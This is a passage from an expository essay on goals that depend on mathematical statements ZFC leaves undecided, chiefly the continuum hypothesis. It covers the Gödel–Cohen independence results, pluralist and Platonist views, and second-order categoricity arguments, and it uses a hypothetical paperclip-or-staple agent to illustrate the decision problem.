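# Goals about mathematical statements that an agent's axioms do not decide

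## What is a goal about a statement that the axioms do not decide?

Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis (CH), a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that Georg Cantor put forward in 1878. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed, in two steps completed in 1963, that the standard axioms do not decide CH. Philosophers and set theorists still disagree about whether it nevertheless has a truth value. The disagreement matters for action when an agent's goals mention CH. An agent might want one thing if CH is true and something else if CH is false, and it must still choose how to act. Whether such a goal has any content, and what would count as achieving it, depends on what mathematical truth is.

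### Axioms, proofs and models

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also requires that a mechanical procedure can recognise the axioms and check each step of a proof. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. It is consistent if it never contains both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory contains every sentence and is no use as a guide. A theory is complete if, for every sentence of its language, either the sentence or its negation is provable. A sentence is independent of the theory if neither it nor its negation is provable.

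The most important theory here is ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. It is about sets, and its only basic relation is membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* gives the axioms in ordinary language. Two sets with the same members are equal. For any two sets, there is a set with exactly those two as members. Every set has a power set, the set of all its subsets. There is an infinite set. The members of a set that satisfy a given formula also form a set. By the axiom of choice, which was controversial for a long time, for any family of non-empty, non-overlapping sets there is a set with exactly one member from each.

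Mathematicians can build nearly everything else from sets. They take 0 to be the empty set, 1 to be the set whose only member is 0, 2 to be the set with members 0 and 1, and go on to construct fractions, real numbers, functions and spaces. Almost all ordinary mathematics then consists of deriving sentences from the axioms of ZFC. So if a statement is independent of ZFC, the ordinary methods of mathematics, taken together, do not settle it.

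Mathematicians usually use models to show that a statement cannot be proved from a set of axioms. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold, and whatever is provable from the axioms holds in every model. Batzoglou (2022), in *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, illustrates this with the axioms of group theory, three short conditions on a way of combining two things to get a third. The integers under addition, the hours on a clock face, and the rotations of a cube all satisfy these axioms. The order of combination does not matter for integers, since 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3. It does matter for rotations of a cube, because a quarter turn to the left and then a quarter turn forward leaves the faces in different places from the same two turns in reverse order. If a sentence holds in one model and fails in another, it is independent of the axioms, which means they neither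 prove nor disprove it.

Mathematicians are not troubled that the group axioms leave open whether order matters. Algebraists meant these axioms to fit many different structures, so asking whether order "really" matters in groups misunderstands them. But many mathematicians have taken the axioms of set theory to describe one thing, the universe of all sets. If they are right, we can still ask whether a statement is true when ZFC does not decide it. There may be no such question if the axioms of ZFC are more like those of group theory.

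Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that can handle a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has a sentence in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute (his first incompleteness theorem), and that no such system can prove its own consistency (his second). Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, describes this as the end of any hope for a mathematical theory of everything. Adding axioms does not settle every sentence, because the enlarged system has undecided sentences of its own if it is still consistent and its axioms are still mechanically recognisable. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence "ZFC is consistent", coded as a statement about whole numbers, though it is doubtful that this sentence is open in the same sense as CH.

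The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel's incompleteness theorems warns against reading them as showing that some truths cannot be proved at all. A sentence is always provable or unprovable in a particular system, and any sentence can be proved trivially in a system that has it as an axiom. This is a minor point in logic, but it looks like a loophole for an agent that has a goal about an undecided sentence and is free to choose its own axioms.

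### The continuum hypothesis

Cantor counted two infinite sets as the same size if one can pair their members one to one with none left over in either set. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, for example, because each n pairs with 2n. There are also no more fractions than whole numbers, though the list that pairs them is slightly more complicated. A set is countable if one can pair its members with the whole numbers in this way.

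In late 1873 Cantor found that the real numbers, the points on a continuous line, are not countable. The proof usually taught today is his later diagonal argument. Suppose we had a complete list of the real numbers between 0 and 1, written as decimals. We can construct a new number whose first digit is 2 if the first digit of the first number is 1, and 1 otherwise. We choose its second digit in the same way from the second digit of the second number, its third from the third digit of the third number, and so on. The new number differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so the list is not complete.

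Infinite sets of real numbers therefore come in at least two sizes. CH states that no size lies between these two, meaning that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. In ZFC, CH is equivalent to 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ is the next infinite size, and 2^ℵ₀ is the size of the set of real numbers.

Cantor spent years on the problem. He proved that no closed set (one that contains all its limit points) has an intermediate size. Pavel Aleksandrov and Mikhail Suslin later extended this to much larger classes of definable sets, so any counterexample must be a more complicated set. David Hilbert put CH first on his 1900 list of open problems and tried and failed to prove it.

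### The two halves of the independence proof

To show that ZFC cannot refute CH, Gödel built a sparse universe of sets in stages indexed by the ordinals, the numbers that continue the count past all the finite ones. In the full universe, each new stage contains every subset of the stage before. Gödel admitted only the subsets that a formula can define from sets already present. All the axioms of ZFC hold in the resulting constructible universe, L, and so does CH. Every real number in L appears at a stage with a countable index, each of those stages adds only countably many real numbers, and there are exactly ℵ₁ countable ordinals. L therefore contains ℵ₁ real numbers, so no set in L has a size strictly between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers. Cohen (2002), in *The Discovery of Forcing*, uses Gödel's notebooks to date this step to June 1937. Gödel announced the result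 in 1938, sketched the proof in 1939 and gave the details in lecture notes about a year later.

Cohen proved the other half in 1963. Gödel had restricted attention to some of the sets in a given universe, and John Shepherdson showed in the 1950s that no restriction of this kind could establish that CH might fail. Cohen instead added sets. He began with a model M of ZFC that contains only countably many sets. Such a model can exist even though ZFC proves that uncountable sets exist, because a set is uncountable *in M* as long as M contains no pairing between that set and the whole numbers. The missing pairing may exist outside M.

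M is countable, so it lacks nearly all sets of whole numbers, which can stand in for real numbers here. Cohen added ℵ₂ new sets. A badly chosen set may encode enough information about M to make the axioms fail in the enlarged structure, so he used a method called forcing. It describes each new set only through finite pieces of information, such as that 5 belongs to it and 8 does not, and ensures that every statement true in the enlarged model is guaranteed by some finite collection of these pieces. Sets chosen this way are called generic, and adding them preserves all the axioms.

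If M was a model of CH, its original ℵ₁ real numbers now form a set larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the new continuum. This intermediate set was already in M, and Cohen added the real numbers that outnumber it. The computer scientist Aaronson (2020), in *The Complete Idiot’s Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, admits that from the age of about 16 he had pictured the reverse, with Cohen adding a set of intermediate size. Cohen still had to show that the enlarged model contained no new pairing that made the old ℵ₂ smaller than it had been in M, because with such a pairing CH could have survived. He recalls that this complication came as a complete surprise and made him uneasy until he had ruled it out. Set theorists can also use forcing to pass from a model in which CH fails to a larger one in which it holds.

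Callard and Yourgrau (2026), in *Who Proved the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis?*, find it odd that popular accounts tend to credit Cohen with the whole result, since everyone agrees that Gödel proved half of it.

### What independence shows about truth

Gödel and Cohen proved that if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when either CH or its negation is added as an axiom. Aaronson emphasises that these results are facts about finite strings of symbols, provable in elementary arithmetic, and that the proofs give an explicit procedure for turning any ZFC proof of CH, or of its negation, into a contradiction within ZFC. More ingenuity or faster computers will therefore not produce a proof of either from the existing axioms, unless those axioms are inconsistent.

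None of this settles whether CH is true, false, or neither. Consistency is a weak property. In Aaronson's example, someone who believes that the moon is made of cheese may have consistent beliefs about the moon. Similarly, if ZFC is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". So the consistency of a sentence and its negation with ZFC does not make them equally plausible. Aaronson thinks CH is different, because models where CH holds and models where it fails are both at least somewhat plausible as pictures of mathematical reality, and each side has its defenders.

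Koellner (2011), in *The Continuum Hypothesis*, sorts reactions to the independence results into two camps. Pluralists hold that the results settled the question of CH by showing that it has no answer. On their view, one may work in a system with CH or in a system with its negation, and there is no further question about which is correct. Non-pluralists hold that the results exposed a weakness in ZFC, which should be remedied by finding well-justified new axioms. Gödel was a non-pluralist, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on set theory, his attitude is the common one among mathematicians. However, according to *Petrification in Contemporary Set Theory*, a study of the pluralism debate, set theorists share no accepted method for deciding whether to add axioms, or which ones to add.

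Koellner counts Cohen among the pluralists, but Cohen's own statement does not fit that label neatly. He could not see how to assert that the continuum exists when nobody could, even in principle, search it for a set of intermediate size. Yet he expected mathematicians to converge on the view that CH is false, and he thought the continuum was larger than ℵ₂. He wrote that the final response to CH would have to be understood in "human, almost sociological terms". This is awkward for anyone with a goal about CH, because mathematicians might one day agree on an answer even though there was no fact for them to get right.

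### Three kinds of goal

"A goal about CH" can mean several things, which are easiest to tell apart by how an agent's success depends on its actions and on whether CH is true.

An agent might want the continuum hypothesis (CH) to be true. If CH has a truth value, nothing the agent does can change it, so every available action scores the same and the goal gives the agent no reason to choose one over another. The wish is still coherent, just as a number theorist can hope that some enormous number is prime without being able to affect whether it is.

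Or the agent might want to find out whether CH is true. It can advance this goal by studying models, looking for new axioms and weighing the arguments for them. This was roughly Gödel's position. The goal concerns the agent's own knowledge, and inquiry serves it whether CH is true or false. The goal presupposes that there is an answer, but an agent could inquire for a very long time before having to confront that presupposition.

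A conditional goal is harder to pursue. For example, an agent might have 1,000 units of wire, each of which can make either one paperclip or one staple. Its score is the number of paperclips if CH is true and the number of staples if CH is false.

| What the agent makes | Score if CH is true | Score if CH is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 paperclips | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 staples | 0 | 1,000 |
| 500 of each | 500 | 500 |
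| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can count the stationery, so the only strange part of this goal is its condition. If the condition were that the trillionth decimal digit of π is even, the agent would compute the digit and start bending wire. But if the condition is CH and the agent waits until it has derived either CH or its negation from ZFC, then it will search forever, provided ZFC is consistent, and never use the wire. This puts it in the bottom row, which is worse than splitting the wire evenly and getting 500 for certain.

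So the agent has to act without a proof. It might assign CH a probability p. A full run of paperclips then has an expected score of 1,000p and a full run of staples 1,000(1 − p), so the agent should make paperclips if p is above one half and staples if p is below it. It is less clear what p would be a probability of if there were no fact about whether CH is true.

The conditional goal is the useful test because the two columns call for opposite uses of the same wire, and the agent loses something if it puts off the choice forever. A philosopher can leave the phrase "CH is true" vague, but an agent that does so won't know what to do with the wire. The instruction is also ambiguous. It could make success depend on whether CH is true or on whether CH is provable in some theory. On the second reading, it matters a great deal which theory that is and whether the agent may change it.

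The agent's situation differs greatly under three views of mathematics. Single-universe Platonism holds that mathematical statements describe one universe of sets that exists independently of us, so one column of the table is the right one even if nobody ever learns which. Formalism holds that mathematics consists of deriving sentences from axioms by rules, with no further facts to describe, so the agent's condition can only be about what follows from some set of axioms. On the multiverse view, there are many equally real universes of sets, CH is true in some and false in others, and the agent's instructions do not specify which universe they concern.

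## Are all undecided statements equally open?

The condition in the wire example could be any statement that ZFC leaves undecided. Suppose the agent should make paperclips if ZFC is consistent and staples if it is not. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that waits for a proof from ZFC again waits forever. But hardly anyone would deny that the question has an answer, since either a contradiction follows from the axioms in finitely many steps or none does. A goal can therefore be definite even if its condition is undecided. For one large class of statements, a short argument even shows that an undecided statement must be true.

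### Checkable counterexamples

The argument applies to statements of the form "every whole number has property P", where a mechanical calculation can tell whether any given number has P. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. To check 100, we go through the smaller primes until we find 3 + 97. If a statement of this form is false, some number n lacks P, and a finite calculation shows this. ZFC can reproduce any finite calculation as a proof, so it proves that n lacks P and therefore refutes the statement. Hence if ZFC does not refute the statement, it is true.

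The reasoning does not work in reverse, because every number may pass the check without a proof in ZFC that they all do.

In *Simpson query*, a post to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, the philosopher Hartry Field (1998) agreed with the logician Stephen Simpson that a proof that Goldbach's conjecture is undecidable in elementary arithmetic would also prove the conjecture. So nobody could know that the conjecture is undecided and still wonder whether it is true. Set theorists, however, have known since 1963 that CH is undecided, and they still wonder whether it is true.

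"ZFC is consistent" has the required form. Logicians code derivations as whole numbers, so the sentence means that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms of ZFC. We can check any given number by decoding it and going through the derivation line by line. So if the sentence is independent of ZFC, it is true. This tells us little new, because an inconsistent theory decides every sentence, and so calling any sentence independent of ZFC already assumes that ZFC is consistent.

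Showing that ZFC does not decide its own consistency takes slightly more than assuming that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent ZFC does not prove its own consistency, but it might still prove that it is inconsistent. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, makes this point about Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and it carries over to ZFC. To rule this out, we have to assume that ZFC never proves that some number has a checkable property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks that property. Anyone who thinks that ZFC proves only truths about whole numbers accepts this assumption.

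The argument does not apply to CH. A counterexample to CH would be a set of intermediate size, and no finite calculation could verify that a set has such a size. The argument also fails for some statements of arithmetic, such as the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. If the conjecture is false, there is a last pair, but no finite search could show that this pair is the last.

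### The axiom "ZFC is inconsistent"

Suppose an agent adds "ZFC is inconsistent" to its axioms. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory is still consistent if ZFC is. Yet it proves that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from ZFC. It also proves, for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not code such a derivation. These results do not formally contradict each other, because no proof can check every number individually. Logicians call such a theory unsound because it proves something false, even though it is consistent.

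In any model of the theory, some element serves as the missing code. This element is an extra "number" that comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers, and it does not code a real derivation, because real derivations have finitely many lines. The theory also proves its own inconsistency, since any contradiction derived from ZFC can also be derived from ZFC plus further axioms. An agent that believed the theory would be sure that its own axioms led to a contradiction, but would reject every candidate it examined.

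Koellner (2009), in *Truth in Mathematics*, uses this kind of case against Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach held that axioms are arbitrary stipulations, neither true nor false, and that only questions such as whether they are consistent have right answers. But Gödel's coding turns questions about consistency into questions about whole numbers, so Reichenbach could not treat consistency as a matter of fact and arithmetic as a matter of stipulation. Koellner adds that the argument does not depend on a contentious notion of truth, because the assumptions needed to show that a theory is consistent with both such a sentence and its negation are already enough to prove the sentence.

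A radical pluralist might still insist that every consistent theory is as good as any other. Koellner (2011), in *Large Cardinals and Determinacy*, finds this view hard even to state. The pluralist accepts the theory with the odd axiom because it is consistent, but its consistency depends on that of the original theory, which the odd axiom denies. Cheng thinks the pluralist can escape by holding only that *if* a theory is consistent, then it is legitimate, without asserting that any theory is consistent. That seems right, but as Cheng also says, the position then offers no guidance in choosing between theories, which an agent needs when deciding how to use its wire.

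### What large cardinals settle

Set theorists can prove "ZFC is consistent" if they add a large cardinal axiom, which states that the universe of sets contains extremely large levels. One of the weakest such axioms is that there is an inaccessible cardinal, a size so large that the sets built up below it form a model of ZFC. A theory with a model is consistent, so ZFC with this axiom proves that ZFC is consistent. This stronger theory does not prove its own consistency, but ZFC with a stronger large cardinal axiom proves it, and a still stronger axiom proves the consistency of that theory in turn.

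The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* makes this idea of strength precise. One theory is at least as strong as another if a translation turns every theorem of the other into a theorem of the first. Adding "ZFC is consistent" to ZFC gives a stronger theory, whereas adding its negation gives a theory of the same strength as ZFC. But ZFC, ZFC with CH and ZFC with the negation of CH are all equally strong. So a preference for stronger theories favours adding "ZFC is consistent" over adding its negation, but doesn't decide between CH and its negation.

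Gödel nevertheless hoped that large cardinal axioms would settle CH. In 1967, Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay published a result that explains why they do not. It applies to models of ZFC that contain a measurable cardinal, which is far larger than the first inaccessible cardinal. Set theorists can use forcing to make CH true or false in such a model, and the collection of pieces of information they need is tiny compared with the measurable cardinal. Levy and Solovay proved that forcing with such a small collection leaves the cardinal measurable. So if the axiom that a measurable cardinal exists is consistent with ZFC, it does not decide CH, because CH holds in some models with a measurable cardinal and fails in others. According to a survey by Honzik, the same is true of virtually every large cardinal defined so far.

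Forcing cannot change the truth of arithmetical statements, because it adds no new whole numbers. Koellner reports that the standard large cardinal axioms effectively settle all questions of lower complexity than CH, but Gödel's programme fails at CH itself, which he had chosen as his test case.

### How far up there are facts

Koellner therefore describes the dispute between pluralists and non-pluralists as a hierarchy of debates. Almost everyone is a non-pluralist about some statements, and people disagree about where non-pluralism should stop. He sees no convincing case for pluralism about statements that concern only whole numbers, and he argues against it for statements about sets of whole numbers. CH is one level higher, among statements about sets of real numbers, and he leaves open the possibility that future mathematics might establish pluralism there.

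Others think fewer statements have definite answers. According to *Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013), the logician Solomon Feferman was committed to the existence of the natural numbers but regarded CH as inherently vague, while the set theorist Joel David Hamkins extends pluralism even to arithmetic. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) defends the view that there is one system of integers and a great variety of everything else.

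Paul Blain Levy (2021), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, thinks these middle positions require more doubt than their holders suppose. In his view, mathematical beliefs rest on intuitions that we must accept or doubt as a whole, so someone who doubts that CH is either true or false should also doubt that third-order arithmetic, the theory in which one can state CH, is consistent. Even if he is right, the two doubts are of different kinds. Someone who doubts that a theory is consistent is unsure whether a contradiction follows from it, but can still think there is a fact about whether one does.

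Cheng also ties confidence to provability, concluding that how well we can justify an undecided arithmetical statement depends on the axioms needed to prove it. In Cheng's view, the case for accepting a statement is decisive when ZFC proves it, as with the Paris–Harrington principle, a combinatorial statement that PA leaves undecided. Harvey Friedman has found statements about finite combinatorial objects that are unprovable in ZFC and imply the consistency of ZFC with large cardinals. Two propositions in a 1998 paper of his reach the level of "subtle" cardinals, which are among the smaller ones, and some of his later statements reach "huge" cardinals, among the largest. When a proof needs small large cardinals, Cheng considers the case still strong for those who accept them. When it needs huge cardinals, Cheng sees no decisive reason at present to prefer the statement to its negation.

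Cheng takes this to weaken the claim that our grasp of the whole numbers is clear enough to settle arithmetic by itself. It does weaken the claim that we can always find the answer, but the question can still have a definite answer. In 2025 Friedman announced a statement explicitly of the form "every whole number has checkable property P" whose strength is at the level of certain large cardinals. If that statement is false, some calculation refutes it, so a goal about it could be definite even if it were hopelessly hard to pursue.

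### Doubts about the whole numbers

The argument from checkable counterexamples relies on "whole number" meaning exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on, each reached in finitely many steps. Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, accepts the argument if "finite" has a definite meaning and rejects it otherwise. If what counts as a whole number is indefinite, then "every whole number has P" might not be definitely true even if 0, 1, 2 and the rest all have P.

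Picollo and Waxman (2024), in *Arithmetical pluralism and the objectivity of syntax*, defend the coherence of a pluralism that begins from this doubt. The argument is that nobody interacts physically with numbers, so only our use of arithmetical words can fix what those words mean. A theory with mechanically recognisable axioms plausibly captures that use, and by Gödel's theorem it leaves some sentences undecided. Perhaps nothing then makes those sentences true or false, and we could add either an undecided sentence or its negation to the theory and speak truly in two different languages.

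Picollo and Waxman take an example from the philosopher Jared Warren, in which a Martian accepts PA together with "PA is inconsistent". Koellner and Hilary Putnam would object that PA's consistency is a matter of fact, so the Martian is wrong if no contradiction follows. Warren replies that the Martian's sentence does not mean what ours does, because Martian "numbers" include some that code no derivation. Picollo and Waxman agree that this answers the objection, but they reject Warren's further conclusion that consistency can be a matter of fact while arithmetical truth is a matter of convention. The Martian must also reason about strings of symbols, if only to measure their length. If it applies mathematical induction to numbers and strings together, it can prove that the two have the same structure (an application of a result called internal categoricity). So "a contradiction follows from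 PA", read directly as a claim about strings, is also true in Martian. A pluralist about arithmetic must therefore be a pluralist about proof too.

They regard this as a coherent position. Pluralists of this kind agree on whether any given series of lines is a proof and disagree only about claims that cover all the infinitely many possible proofs. But "CH is independent of ZFC" is such a claim, and so is "PA leaves some sentences undecided", which was the pluralist's starting point. An agent that gave up on truth and pursued provability instead would face the same doubt.

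Field tried to use physics to show that "finite" has a definite meaning. *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field* (Franzen 1998) sets out the argument, which concerns sequences of events that have a first and a last member, with at least one second between any two members. If there are arbitrarily long finite sequences of this kind but no infinite ones, then a collection is finite exactly when we can match its members one to one with the members of such a sequence. So if "event", "earlier" and "second" have definite meanings, "finite" seems to have one too.

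The assumption might be false, since it depends on what time is like. Franzen's more serious objection is that the assumption itself mentions finite sequences, and someone who finds "finite" indefinite will find "finite sequence of events" no clearer. Field conceded that his argument would not persuade such a person. He meant it for people who already believe that "finite" is definite and wonder how it could be. Warren and Waxman argue in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth* (2019) that physics would not help even if it allowed a computer to carry out infinitely many steps in a finite time.

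If nothing makes "finite" definite, Field thinks we may be forced to accept that every undecided sentence is indeterminate, even when any counterexample to it could be checked. He calls this view weird but coherent, and admits it implies that our best mathematical theory could not be determinately consistent. This seems a good reason to keep looking for a mistake in the doubt that "finite" is definite.

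### A goal about consistency and a goal about CH

Suppose, then, that arithmetic is definite, and that the agent should again make paperclips if ZFC is consistent and staples if it is not. If ZFC is inconsistent, an agent that lists derivations one after another will eventually find a contradiction and know that it should make staples, though this might take longer than it has. If ZFC is consistent, the search never ends, and the agent must rely on other evidence, such as the absence of any contradiction so far. Its probability that ZFC is consistent is its probability that no derivation of a contradiction exists. If it adopted the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" and made 1,000 staples, it would still score 0 if there were no such derivation, because adopting the axiom would not create one. If the agent learned that CH is independent of ZFC, it would know to make paperclips, because only a consistent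 theory leaves any statement undecided.

When the condition is CH, no calculation could show the agent that it had chosen wrongly. Deriving a contradiction from ZFC with CH would not count against CH in particular, since Gödel showed that ZFC would then be inconsistent too. Large cardinal axioms do not settle CH either. One column of the agent's table is the right one only if sets of real numbers, and not just whole numbers, are definite, and nothing about arithmetic guarantees that.

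## If there is one universe of sets, does the goal have a definite object?

If single-universe Platonism is correct, a set of real numbers of intermediate size either exists or doesn't, so one column of the agent's table is correct. In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse*, Hamkins (2011) describes single-universe Platonism as the commonly held view, but argues against it.

But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* points out that mathematical objects might exist even if our words don't pick them out precisely enough to give every statement a truth value. So for the agent's goal to have a definite object, there must be a universe in which CH is true or false, and the agent's word "set" must refer to that universe.

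### Gödel's realism

In his essay "What is Cantor's continuum problem?" (1947, revised 1964; both versions are in his *Collected Works Volume II*, 1989), Gödel argued that the problem has a right answer. In 1947, 16 years before Cohen's proof, he already expected that the accepted axioms would not decide CH, and he argued that a proof of this would not settle whether CH is true. If the axioms describe some well-determined reality, he reasoned, then CH is true or false in that reality, and its independence shows only that the axioms describe that reality incompletely.

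In Gödel's concept of set, we start with the whole numbers, form sets of them, then sets of those sets, and continue through infinitely many stages. At each stage, any combination of the available objects counts as a set, whether or not anyone could define it. But the axioms of set theory also hold in L, which admits only definable sets. Gödel took this as a sign that the axioms were too weak to settle CH, because the number of sets of whole numbers depends on which sets are admitted.

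In 1952 a critic suggested that if CH proved undecidable, the question of its truth would become meaningless, as had happened with Euclid's parallel postulate once mathematicians showed that non-Euclidean geometry is consistent. Gödel replied that this happens only if we leave the basic terms uninterpreted. If "line" means the path of a light ray, it still makes sense to ask whether the parallel postulate is true. He thought that mathematical intuition supplies the meaning in set theory, and he compared this intuition to sense perception because the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". In his view we form our idea of sets from something more basic that is given to us, much as we form our idea of physical objects, and he did not claim that intuition gives us immediate knowledge of sets.

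Gödel also suspected that CH is false, because it has consequences he found highly implausible. For example, CH implies that there is a set with as many points as the whole line, such that any collection of intervals that meets every stretch of the line covers all but countably many points of the set, however short the intervals are. Gödel expected mathematicians to discover new axioms that would disprove CH.

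An agent that agreed with him would lean towards staples. It might never learn whether it had chosen well, but its probability for CH would at least concern a matter of fact, as would its probability for an uncomputed digit of π.

### Second-order logic and Zermelo's theorem

One idea is that the agent's word "set" comes to be about Gödel's universe through a description so full that no other structure fits it. The usual axioms of ZFC cannot provide such a description, because they belong to first-order logic, whose variables range only over the objects under discussion, in this case sets. ZFC therefore has to express the separation axiom as an infinite list, with one entry for each formula. Under each entry, the members of any given set that satisfy the formula form a set. There are only countably many formulas, but an infinite set has uncountably many subsets, so the list does not cover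 most of them.

Second-order logic adds variables that range over collections of objects. The standard example, as the logician Jouko Väänänen notes, is the induction axiom for whole numbers. It states that for every collection X, if 0 is in X and n + 1 is in X whenever n is, then every whole number is in X. A single second-order separation axiom states that for any set and any collection, the members of the set that are also in the collection form a set. Logicians call a model full if its second-order variables range over every collection of objects in the model.

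In 1930 Ernst Zermelo showed how much the second-order axioms determine. Maddy and Väänänen (2022) explain his proof in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*. He first sorted the sets in any full model into levels. The bottom level is empty, each successor level contains every subset of the one before, and each limit level is the union of all earlier levels. The axiom of foundation, which rules out sets that belong to themselves and similar cases, guarantees that every set is in some level.

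We can match any two full models level by level, starting from the bottom. If they match up to some level, any collection of objects from that level in one model corresponds to a collection in the other. Both models are full, so each has a set for every such collection, and the next levels match as well. The matching can stop only when one model runs out of levels. So either the two models have the same structure, or one has the structure of an initial part of the other, cut off at an inaccessible cardinal. Logicians call a theory categorical if all its models have the same structure, and they call Zermelo's result quasi-categoricity because the models may still differ in height.

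This difference in height does not affect CH. The statement concerns whole numbers, sets of whole numbers, sets of those sets, and pairings among them, and all of these appear within a few levels of the first infinite one. Every full model of second-order ZFC contains these levels, so all the full models agree about CH. Zermelo noticed this himself. In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel expressed it in terms of second-order consequence: either CH follows from second-order ZFC or its negation does, where "follows" means that it is true in every full model. (This would be an empty result if there were no full models, and Zermelo postulated an endless series of inaccessible cardinals to supply them.)

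Kreisel's conclusion doesn't show whether CH or its negation follows. The argument is that CH is either true or false at the levels that all full models share, so it has the same truth value in every full model. An agent could use this to choose between paperclips and staples only if it already knew whether CH is true at those levels. Derivation won't help it either, because no mechanical rules derive everything that follows in Kreisel's sense, and the usual rules for second-order logic still leave CH undecided. *Second order or set theory* warns that any comparison of second-order logic with set theory must make clear whether it concerns models or proofs, and second-order ZFC fixes CH only in the sense that concerns models.

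### The circularity objection

Someone who doubts that CH has a truth value probably doubts that "every set of real numbers" has a definite meaning. The second-order variables of a full model range over *every* collection, including every collection of real numbers, so assuming that "full model" has a definite meaning assumes what this person doubts.

Zermelo's theorem is provable in ZFC, so it holds inside every model of ZFC. The structures that count as full inside a model all satisfy CH if CH is true in that model, and all violate it if CH is false there, as it is in some of Cohen's models. People living in two models that differ on CH could both give Zermelo's proof and conclude that CH has a definite answer, but their answers would be opposite.

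According to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021), philosophers know Kreisel best for two arguments, one of which is that CH has a definite truth value. Maddy and Väänänen think this reading is wrong, since Kreisel raised the worry about circularity himself, in an endnote. He mainly wanted to show that CH is undecided in a different way from other statements. Even the second-order axioms of geometry don't decide the parallel postulate, and even the second-order version of Zermelo's earlier axioms doesn't decide the replacement axiom, but CH is undecided only by first-order axioms. This difference supports Gödel against the comparison with geometry. But the agent can conclude only that, if "every collection" has one definite meaning, CH has a truth value.

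### Internal categoricity

More recent work tries to avoid the circle by doing without full models. The philosopher Charles Parsons imagined two speakers, Kurt and Michael, who both accept the Peano axioms, and asked how one could know that the other's "numbers" have the same structure as his own. His answer depends on treating induction as open-ended, with each speaker prepared to apply it to any well-defined predicate, including those he learns from the other. Vann McGee extended the idea to set theory. He added an axiom that the things that are not sets form a set, took the variables to range over absolutely everything, and argued that the axioms then determine even the height of the universe, which Zermelo had left open.

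Meadows (2025), in *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse*, explains a version due to Väänänen that needs only first-order logic. Two speakers share a domain of objects, but each has their own membership relation. Both relations satisfy ZFC, and each speaker may use formulas containing both relations in the separation and replacement axioms. One can then define a matching between the two speakers' sets and prove that it preserves membership, so CH is true of the first speaker's sets exactly when it is true of the second's.

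This argument depends on the shared vocabulary. Suppose Kurt's sets are those of Cohen's starting model M, and Michael's are those of the enlarged model, which contains a new set G of whole numbers. If Kurt may borrow Michael's vocabulary, he can form the condition "n belongs to G", and his separation axiom then requires a set of exactly those numbers. M has no such set, so M does not satisfy Kurt's axioms once he reads them as open-ended. Meadows's reason for reading them this way is that people who accept the replacement axiom mean it to cover any way of assigning outputs to the members of a set, and the list of formulas only approximates this intention.

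The theorem seems to me to rule out one kind of misunderstanding, because an agent that stood in this relation to the person who gave it the goal could prove that its CH is true if and only if that person's is. But it would not follow that either version of CH has a truth value. Suppose both speakers use the membership relation of any model of ZFC. Both versions are then true if CH holds in the model and false if it fails, and the combined axioms allow either case.

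Cheng, discussing the analogous theorem for arithmetic, observes that a pluralist need not agree to merge the two languages. Meadows studied a theory by the set theorist John Steel that describes a collection of universes, some satisfying CH and others not. He found that the theory is internally categorical when generated from one set of axioms but not when generated from another, so a theory can be internally categorical and still leave CH without a single answer. Maddy and Väänänen conclude that categoricity arguments have worked better for clarifying matters inside mathematics than for settling metaphysical questions about it.

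### Putnam's unintended interpretations

Hilary Putnam (1980) argues in *Models and Reality* that nothing about how we use the word "set" could single out Gödel's universe. He starts from the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. If a first-order theory with a countable vocabulary has a model, it has a countable one. So if set theory has any models, it has countable ones like Cohen's M. Everyone agrees that such a model is not what we mean by the universe of sets. Putnam asks what makes it the wrong one. He thinks that unless we credit the mind with a mysterious power to grasp sets directly, we can appeal only to the theories we accept and to what we can observe or measure.

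He then describes an interpretation that respects both and makes every set constructible. The statement that every set is constructible, written V = L, implies CH. Gödel came to think that V = L is false. Suppose he was right, and even that the results of physical measurements encode a real number that is not constructible. Putnam proves that any countable collection of real numbers belongs to a model of ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and V = L whose whole numbers are the ordinary ones.

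The proof begins by coding the collection as a single real number s. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, it is enough to find a countable model containing s, and a real number can code a countable model too. So the claim to prove is that for every real number s, some real number codes a suitable model containing s. This claim is true in L, because if s is in L, then L itself is a suitable model, and L contains a countable model that has the same true sentences and still contains s. Joseph Shoenfield had shown that any statement of this logical form that is true in L is true in the whole universe, so the claim holds for every s, including those outside L.

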